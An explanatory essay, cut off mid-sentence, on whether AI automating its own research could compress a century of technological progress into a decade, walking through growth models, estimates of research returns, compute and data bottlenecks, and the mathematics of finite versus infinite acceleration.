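# Could an intelligence explosion compress a century of progress into a decade, and could society respond in time?

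## What does it mean to compress a century of progress into a decade?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems taking over the work of building better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Some researchers now think an intelligence explosion could come within the next decade. They expect the acceleration to spread from AI to technology as a whole, so that a hundred years of discoveries and inventions would fit into about ten. A few think even a thousand years of progress could fit into that time.

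Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make". The process becomes an explosion when it repeats. The first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building machines than the one before. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit.

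Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it leaves open how much better each would be and how long each would take to build. If the improvements shrank quickly enough, the series would stall. Good also judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, in a passage reproduced on the website organism.earth. Nobody built one in that time. His wrong forecast doesn't refute the mechanism, which nobody could test while computers were unable to do research, but it is a good reason to judge the mechanism and the timetable separately.

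### The vocabulary

AI R&D is the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Ord uses the phrase very broadly, to cover people doing almost all of the work with a little help from AI, AI doing all of it, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement in this sense can therefore happen without an explosion. The word "self" is slightly misleading, since a system may improve its own files or help to build an entirely new system. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" is "meant in a purely structural way", in that the process feeds back into itself, and it implies nothing about selfhood.

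The phrase has become popular only recently. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) found 173 records on the preprint server arXiv with the phrase or a variant in the title or abstract. Of these, 153 dated from 2026, including 55 from the first seventeen days of October. The count includes surveys and position papers, so it is a better measure of attention than of findings.

Compute means the hardware and computing time that developers use to train, test and run AI systems. Software progress is improvement from better algorithms, data and code with the same stock of chips. Developers can use better software almost at once, but they have to wait for factories to produce better chips.

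The term "intelligence explosion" has two definitions in use. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that fits years of AI advances into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) studies a stricter version, in which the acceleration sustains itself through software while compute and human labour stay fixed. A single jump to ten times the old pace, followed by steady progress at the new pace, would meet only the first definition. The discussion below uses the first definition except where a model requires the second.

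Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing people. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one many years. Usage of this term also varies. Fortune (2025) explained it as the moment when AI begins to improve itself, rather than a period.

### Three clocks

Claims about compressed progress often don't make clear what is speeding up. At least three processes matter, and they can move at different speeds.

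The AI clock measures the capabilities of AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had this clock in mind when he argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also started from AI speeding up AI research and raised the prospect of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month".

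The century claim concerns the technology clock, which measures what people can build, cure and explain. The fullest statement of the claim is *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the moral philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. The paper defines "technological progress" very broadly, to include new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made a narrower prediction. In a passage quoted in Lockwood's *From Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten.

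The institutional clock measures how fast people deliberate, and how fast legislatures, courts, regulators and companies can decide and act.

Rapid progress in AI does not guarantee rapid progress in technology more broadly. Chan and colleagues call for governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, but they allow that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much. Experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and new products have to comply with regulation. Conversely, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI labour could deliver a century of progress in a decade even if AI research never became self-accelerating, so it is consistent to reject the intelligence explosion and still accept the compressed century. Evidence about the pace of AI progress is therefore a poor guide to the pace of technological progress. For example, a measurement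 showing that AI companies write code faster is relevant to the first, but bears only weakly on how soon a new drug reaches patients.

Some forecasters also dispute the century claim. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill volunteered that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his views. They tend to reason from long-run trends, and the pace of technological progress has been quite stable for a hundred years.

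### The compressed century

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the speed by imagining everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. As the colonial empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year.

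If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days, and President Kennedy would have had twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

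But if every process in history sped up by the same amount, nothing of substance would change, because the same events would happen in the same order. Problems arise when some processes don't speed up, and the most important of these is human thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version of the thought experiment, in which technology from 1925 to 2025 advances exactly as it did but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This is much like the tenfold acceleration, because people have a tenth of the usual waking time to understand each invention, argue about it and decide what to do.

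The waking-hours version is the better guide to what the claim implies. The missile crisis shrinks to 31 hours only if diplomacy speeds up along with physics, and nobody predicts that diplomats will negotiate ten times faster. If only technology sped up, a crisis could still take thirteen days, unless new weapons forced a quicker answer. But about as much new technology would arrive in those thirteen days as used to arrive in four months.

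Institutions also add delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the American approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine against COVID-19. Even in that emergency, the regulator's key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the rules require at least fifteen days' public notice of such meetings. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill suggested that companies might hand decisions to AI quite quickly, while governments would lag because of concerns about data privacy, procurement and legitimacy.

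The paper claims only that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with an accelerated decade, and explicitly not that such a decade would be worse than an ordinary one. In the interview, MacAskill said he personally thinks the pace would probably be too fast and that he would recommend slowing it.

### The arithmetic

The speed-up factor is how many years of progress at the earlier pace happen in one calendar year. A century in a decade is an average factor of 10, and a millennium in a decade is an average factor of 100. A year's worth of earlier progress takes about five weeks at a factor of 10 and under four days at a factor of 100.

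The amount of progress that happens during a delay is the length of the delay multiplied by the factor. If a legislature needs two years to pass a law and technology is moving at a factor of 10, twenty years' worth of progress at the earlier pace will happen before the law passes. At a factor of 100, it would be two hundred years' worth. Even the fifteen days' notice for a vaccine meeting would span five months' worth at a factor of 10.

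An average can hide a great deal, because an accelerating process does most of its work late. Take the pace at the start as one year of progress per year and suppose that it doubles smoothly every *D* years. Adding up the pace over ten years gives a total of

(*D* / ln 2) × (2^(10/*D*) − 1)

years of progress, where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a doubling every two years the decade holds about 89 years of progress. With a doubling every year it holds about 1,476.

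| | Pace doubles every two years | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Pace at the end of the decade | 32 times the starting pace | 1,024 times the starting pace |
| Progress in the first five years | 13 years | 45 years |
| Progress in the last five years | 76 years | 1,431 years |
| Progress in the whole decade | 89 years | 1,476 years |

Forecasts of a century and a millennium of progress in a decade assume similar doubling times, though they sound very different. A pace of progress that doubles every 23 months yields a century in the decade, and one that doubles in a little under 13 months yields a millennium. A forecaster who is unsure whether the doubling time is nearer one year or two therefore cannot say which to expect.

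Both totals rest on the strong assumption that the doubling continues steadily for ten years. If the pace instead doubled every year for five years and then stayed at 32 times its starting level, the decade would contain about 205 years of progress, which is still a lot but far less than 1,476.

Lockwood also quotes a remark by Amodei, who is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Taken literally, these positions conflict, because fitting 1,000 years of progress into ten years requires at least one year with 100 years' worth or more. They are consistent if his scepticism applies to the early years, before the acceleration has built up.

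### What is a year of progress?

Progress has no agreed unit, so "a year of progress" is not a fixed quantity. For calculations about technology in general, MacAskill and Moorhouse equate a year of ordinary progress with 1.25% growth in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Compounded over a century, that growth multiplies productivity by about three and a half.

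Over a thousand years, the same rate would multiply productivity roughly 250,000 times, a far larger change than the popular picture of a compressed millennium suggests. In the interview, MacAskill illustrated that picture with a mediaeval king who has to go from bows and arrows to atomic weapons within a decade, while also learning that he descends from monkeys. The king experiences the last thousand years, when progress was mostly slow. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that economic growth rates have risen substantially over the very long run. "A millennium in a decade" can therefore mean either the progress of the last thousand years or the greater progress of a thousand years at the present rate.

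Measuring progress in AI is harder still. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which researchers usually rate on the Elo scale. Their Elo ratings have risen at a roughly constant rate, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially. Whether progress looks steady or explosive therefore depends on the scale, and researchers often don't agree on which scale is the natural one.

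One way around the problem is to compare dates. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to picture the technology of 2125 if progress continued at about its usual rate, and then to imagine all of it arriving within ten years. This requires no scale, but it requires a guess about a future that nobody will observe. It also works better for one field than for all of them together. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up far more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. MacAskill's example in the interview was an ideal trial of how early diet affects life expectancy, which would take about seventy years however clever the people or machines running it. If a decade brought two centuries of progress in mathematics and fifteen years of progress in nutrition science, someone would have to decide how much each field should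 count before there could be a single speed-up factor.

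## How could AI research accelerate itself?

Many technologies help improve themselves. For example, engineers design computer chips with software that runs on earlier chips, so each generation makes the next a little easier to design. People still do most of the thinking, which keeps this feedback loop weak. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could differ because it might take over much more of the thinking. As AI systems replace researchers on more tasks, each improvement in software speeds up a larger share of the research behind the next improvement.

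Better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, since a company can run more copies of them, run them faster and give them harder problems. The larger workforce then builds still better AI systems, which join the workforce in turn. AI progress would probably slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. That is a reason to expect a larger workforce to speed progress up. But ten times as many researchers would not necessarily make progress ten times faster, and most of the dispute is over how much faster it would be.

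AI systems could also design better hardware, and some early models of an intelligence explosion relied on this. Ord credits the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Hans Moravec (1999) with equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This feedback is slow because better chips take years to manufacture and install, so recent papers concentrate on feedback through software alone, with the amount of compute staying roughly constant.

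### The size of the workforce

AI systems read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, or ten trillion. To convert tokens into researchers, they use results from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI systems generated 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. If 500,000 tokens are worth one researcher's working day, the company could run

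10^13 ÷ (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7

researchers, or 20 million. The conversion rate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, so they give a range from 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers today.

The estimate assumes AI systems that match top experts at AI research and cost no more to run than current systems. An expert-level system might need far more tokens to do a day's worth of difficult research. The estimate also gives all of OpenAI's capacity to research, leaving none for customers. Still, if the company set aside a tenth of its capacity for research and each researcher-day took ten times as many tokens, it could run 200,000 automated researchers, many more than any AI company employs.

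This workforce could also grow quickly without new chips. According to price data that Chan and colleagues cite, the cost of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many automated researchers after between eight months and two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in price, so software improvements alone would take longer.

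### The race against harder problems

A growing workforce doesn't guarantee accelerating progress, because researchers tend to solve the easy problems first. AI developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between the size of their models and the amount of data, as Tadepalli notes, and they can't make those gains again. In fields as different as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware, keeping progress at the same rate has taken more and more researchers.

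In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, start from the point at which AI does all AI research. They ask whether the automated workforce would grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. Their answer depends on one ratio, the growth of software quality divided by the growth of the research effort that produced it.

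The usual model of the race comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation across a whole economy. Applied to AI software, it has the form

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where

- *A* is software quality. If this year's methods reach a given level of performance with a third of the compute that last year's needed, *A* has tripled. The compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.
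- dA/dt is the speed at which *A* is rising.
- *E* is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for their speed and skill.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same staff can keep doubling software quality at a steady rate forever. If β is 1, their rate of improvement halves each time software quality doubles.

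Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, *E* stays the same while *A* rises, so the growth rate falls. Historically, companies and governments have offset this by hiring more researchers.

Full automation ties *E* to *A*. Suppose that every improvement makes AI systems cheaper to run. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so *E* doubles as well. Improvements that make training cheaper fit less neatly, because they give a company more capable researchers instead of more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to these gains too, and call the assumption "potentially questionable". In both cases *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

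(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β)

where *c* is another constant, equal to *k*^λ. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, and progress accelerates. The same condition can be written as *r* = λ/β > 1, where *r* is the returns to research effort.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explain *r* as the number of times software quality doubles when research input doubles. Quality therefore doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2. With an *r* of 1.4, doubling the workforce would eventually make software about 2.6 times better, which would make the workforce 2.6 times larger, more than the initial doubling. With an *r* of 0.5, the same doubling would yield a workforce only 1.4 times larger, and each further round would add less. With an *r* of exactly 1, software quality keeps growing at a constant rate.

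The step from *A* to *E* is a weak point in the derivation, since it treats better researchers as equivalent to more researchers. Tadepalli points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord prefers to call the process a "labour explosion", and regards the model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on raising their own intelligence and would presumably do best by increasing both their numbers and their intelligence. His inference is reasonable as long as extra copies are worth about as much as the model assumes, but the lower bound is too high if a million mediocre researchers achieve little more than a thousand.

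### A worked example

Chan and colleagues work through the case of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, for which *r* is about 1.39. The difference λ − β is 0.39. Each time software quality doubles, its growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. They take the first doubling to last 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of how long software progress alone now needs to halve the compute for training. Nine doublings then take

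4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

and the growth rate passes ten times its starting level during the ninth.

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | Software quality, relative to the start | Pace, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 8 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 64 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 512 | 11.4 |

Most of the acceleration comes late. After ten months the pace has only a little more than doubled, and the remaining seven months take it past ten times the original. If doubling times kept shrinking this way, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, and software quality would become infinite. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth, a stricter sense than the usual one. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects literally infinite growth. Physical limits must bring *r* below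 1 at some point, but the model could still describe a long stretch of progress before then.

The figure of 17 months depends heavily on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of current software progress that include threefold and tenfold improvement a year. If software improves threefold a year, the first doubling would take 7.6 months and the pace of progress would take about 29 months to rise tenfold, compared with about 14 months if software improves tenfold a year. The example also assumes that software is still improving at its present rate when full automation begins, so it leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of automated researchers to a staff of thousands.

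Such a jump could matter even if *r* were below 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.625, which makes *r* 0.8, and automation multiplies the research workforce by ten overnight. In the model, the pace of software progress roughly triples at once, then declines as the problems get harder. By the time it has fallen back to its old level, software is 10,000 times better than before the jump. If software quality had been doubling every 4.5 months, the burst fits about five years of progress into three. That would be a large acceleration, though not an explosion. Ho and Whitfill caution that *r* mainly governs the long run, and that the short run may be more complicated.

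### Where the numbers come from

The values 1.40 and 1.01 are averages of estimates for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn from rewards) and language models. Ho and Whitfill, who published the estimates through the research institute Epoch AI, measured research effort by counting the papers published in each subfield. For results, they used existing estimates of how fast software in that subfield had improved. These gave only an average growth rate, not a year-by-year record, so they used a Bayesian method, which starts from a wide range of plausible values and narrows it with the data.

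The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest, but they are very uncertain. The 90% credible interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, meaning that the true value has a 90% probability of being in that range if the statistical model is right. The intervals for the other two subfields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. In both, progress would fade at the lower end, and at the upper end it would accelerate faster than in the worked example.

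Counting papers is a crude way to measure research on language models. Many of the people who build them never publish, and some important ideas came from outside the subfield. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second approach, based on spending and staff at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. If software quality has grown steadily, *r* equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They estimated that the company's spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, equivalent to multiplying by about 3.7 and 2.3 each year. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of research spending, and staff one third puts the growth of inputs at about 1.15 a year. Software quality grew at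 about 1.1, or threefold a year, which makes *r* about 0.96.

Two methods from the same authors thus give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold for language models. The OpenAI figure is also sensitive to the estimated rate of software progress, rising and falling with it. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect include 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale, 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale, and tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. OpenAI works at the largest scale. If its inputs grew as Ho and Whitfill suppose, 2.5-fold progress implies an *r* of about 0.8, and tenfold progress implies an *r* of about 2.

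### Why the true value could be lower or higher

Compute grew very fast over the years these estimates cover, which probably makes *r* look higher than it would be in a software-only loop. Research effort and compute rose together, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from ideas and how much from having more chips to use them on. Some ideas also produce large gains only at large scale. The transformer greatly outperforms earlier designs when trained with a lot of compute, but, as Chan and colleagues note, its advantage is fairly small with little compute. If researchers had invented it with a small, fixed stock of chips, they would have recorded a much smaller improvement.

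Other problems with the data make *r* look lower than it is. Most estimates count only improvements in pretraining, not those in later stages of training or in the software that lets a model use tools, so they understate what researchers achieved. The OpenAI figures leave out academic researchers, whose numbers and compute have probably grown more slowly than the company's. Including them would lower the growth rate of inputs and raise the estimate of *r*, although Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that academic ideas may be less useful at the scale on which AI companies work. Finally, if no number of mediocre researchers can match one outstanding researcher, the model understates what better AI systems would add to the workforce.

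Some errors could push the result in either direction. Existing estimates of *r* for AI measure how efficiently developers can train models, but the number of automated researchers depends most directly on how efficiently a company can run them. Nobody knows whether returns to research are similar for the two. Economists also developed the model for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, whereas full automation might multiply those inputs many times over within a few years.

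There is no reliable estimate of the size of any of these biases. The effect of growing compute is arguably the most worrying for the argument, because all of the historical progress took place while compute was growing, and in a software-only loop it would not grow. The loop may also run short of data, time or compute for experiments, which are separate obstacles from a low *r*.

### Different meanings of *r*

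Papers on the subject use *r* for different quantities. Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β, as do Ho and Whitfill. Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β, the power to which *A* is raised in the equation for dA/dt under full automation. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates, but they give different distances from that threshold.

The two values are almost identical in the worked example because β is close to 1. But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of progress by 2.6. Economists normally assume λ is at most 1, since researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that exponents above 1 are unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate λ and β separately, and hope the ratio is still about right.

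If they are right about the ratio, the threshold result survives, but the timetable may not, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both exponents leaves the ratio unchanged and nearly doubles the time that the pace takes to rise tenfold:

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.70, β = 0.505 |
|---|---|---|
| *r* in Chan and colleagues, λ/β | 1.39 | 1.39 |
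| *r* in Ord, 1 + λ − β | 1.39 | 1.20 |
| Time until the pace is ten times higher | 17 months | 32 months |

Cunningham and colleagues drop the assumption of full automation and multiply three numbers: the returns to research effort (λ/β), how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. Setting *E* proportional to *A* amounts to assuming that the last two multiply to 1. If people still did so much of the research that those two numbers multiplied to only 0.5, an *r* of 1.39 would give a product of about 0.7 for all three, and the loop would not sustain itself. Their rough calibration with recent data gives a product below 1, though it appears to be rising.

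Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress that the single quantity *A* combines. Efficiency is how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of compute on tasks they already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. Each has its own rate of return, and in his model both must exceed 1. Improving efficiency alone leaves progress limited by the tasks that still need people, while improving capability alone spreads the same compute over more tasks. He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

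When he drew a value for each input at random from its range of uncertainty, 49% of the draws led to a self-sustaining acceleration. The rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. Acceleration became self-sustaining in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

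## What could slow or stop the acceleration?

Tadepalli's simulation tests only whether AI labour can replace human labour in AI research. It leaves out compute shortages, so an acceleration that sustains itself in the simulation could still fail in practice for lack of chips. A lack of training data, tasks that only people can do and long training runs could also hold it back.

### Compute for experiments

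Researchers have to test their ideas for training models better, and that takes compute. If a company had a million automated researchers but the same chips as before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Forethought's research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks this bottleneck among the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

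The problem is more serious if labour is a poor substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for having fewer experiments, for example by designing each one more carefully. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and extra researchers help less and less. The table shows the standard formula when labour and compute start out equally important and compute stays fixed.

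| Size of the research workforce | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | Research effort if σ = 1 | Research effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times larger | 2 times higher | 10 times higher | 30 times higher |
| 10,000 times larger | 2 times higher | 100 times higher | 2,550 times higher |

If σ is 0.5, a larger workforce can at most double the research effort, however large it gets. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed staff of human researchers could also cause an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that λ is larger than β.

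Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. That pattern suggests that compute and labour are easy to substitute for each other, and it gives an estimate for σ of 2.58.

Their second estimate counts experiments instead of raw compute. A test on a tiny model may be a poor guide to the largest models, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of full-scale experiments it could run. The largest training runs grew so fast that each full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute,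 which suggests that researchers could not replace it. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

In both versions, a software-only loop has a fixed stock of chips. The disagreement is over how much clever researchers could do with those chips, judging by the past decade.

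The record is thin, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, but the second version needs to measure that number. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, in which experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were stable, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could distort both results.

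The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but when they calculated that price differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1.

Better extrapolation from small experiments could ease the bottleneck. If researchers could predict how the largest models behave from experiments a thousandth of their size, they could run a thousand times as many. But in Whitfill and Wu's model a fixed advantage does not remove the bottleneck, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small scales already works, and think more research could plausibly improve it. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour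 and compute, which could settle much of the question of how far the bottleneck slows progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

A shortage of compute would probably slow progress to the pace of chip supply rather than end it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill argue in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that even if the software feedback loop stalled, the slower feedback through chip design and production could eventually produce very fast progress.

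### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet data to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for a system that is better than they are.

In mathematics and coding, developers have found a way around both problems. A model generates many attempts, an automatic check picks out the successful ones, and the model learns from them. AI research offers similar checks, since an agent can change some training code and measure whether the model learns faster. Biology has fewer such checks, because experiments are often slow, noisy or expensive.

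A shortage of data might therefore hold back other AI abilities while AI research still accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. In their model, algorithmic progress can keep accelerating without any acceleration in economic output. Ord similarly argues that present methods might plateau, even with unlimited compute, in domains where answers can't be checked automatically.

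### Tasks that resist automation

The slowest steps in a process limit how fast the whole can go. If research tasks must be done one after another and people still have to do a tenth of the original work at the old speed, research can become at most ten times faster. If AI does the other nine tenths at ten times human speed, research becomes only a little more than five times faster. To make it a hundred times faster, people would have to do less than 1% of the original work. In Tadepalli's model, the share that only people can do shrinks as AI improves, so the outcome depends on how quickly that share shrinks.

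The same problem can arise inside the technology. Suppose training a model has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI can help improve only the second. If AI makes that stage a thousand times more efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient, because the first stage still needs as much compute as before. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a piece of software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect limits like these to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can help with the part that holds it back.

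There is little evidence about which tasks will resist automation longest. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with new model designs. Research judgement, which researchers often call taste, may also resist automation for longer. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But they argue that such bottlenecks need not prevent an intelligence explosion, citing a model by Davidson and others in which one still happens if AI automates research on both software and hardware quickly enough. The model shows that this is possible in principle, but it can't show how quickly automation will reach the hardest tasks.

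### Long training runs

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement had to wait for a new training run, only about four rounds of improvement would fit in a year, and a tenfold speed-up would require each round to deliver two and a half years' worth of progress. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the wait. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training run, and more efficient methods can reach a given capability with less training, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

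Models of an intelligence explosion usually leave out this wait. Their growth equations describe a continuous process, in which a slightly better AI immediately starts to build a still better one. Ord examined what happens when the wait is included, and also found that even without it, accelerating growth doesn't have to become infinite.

### Faster than exponential without becoming infinite

In the usual model, an *r* above 1 makes software quality, *A*, infinite at a definite date. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical line, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote. It is easy to conclude that faster-than-exponential growth always ends this way, but Ord shows that the conclusion depends on making dA/dt proportional to a power of *A*. His counterexample is

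dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log *A*, which rises as *A* rises, so growth is faster than exponential. Starting from *A*₀, the solution is

A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

With this solution, *A* squares itself every 0.69 units of time. Starting from 2, it grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536, but it remains finite at every date. If the equation were dA/dt = A² instead, *A* would go from 2 to infinity in half a unit of time.

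There is a general way to tell the two cases apart. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to climb from *A*₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth becomes infinite at a definite date only if this total time is finite. For *A*², the total is 1/*A*₀. For *A* log *A*, the total increases without limit as *A* rises, so growth never becomes infinite at a definite date.

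An equation like A log A could arise if *A* were the number of automated researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of *A*, because they learn a little from each other's work. Ord concedes that only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, and that harder problems or duplicated work could easily push growth outside that range. The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time between improvements.

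### Generation time

Generation time is how long one round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the improved system it helped to build. Ord compares the loop to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, each round takes about a tenth of a second, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are too short to matter for sound, but in AI research they could last months.

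Growth in steps can't become infinite if the generation time stays the same. Any stretch of calendar time contains a finite number of rounds, and each round adds a finite amount. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum. For *A* to reach infinity by a definite date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before that date, so the sum

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …

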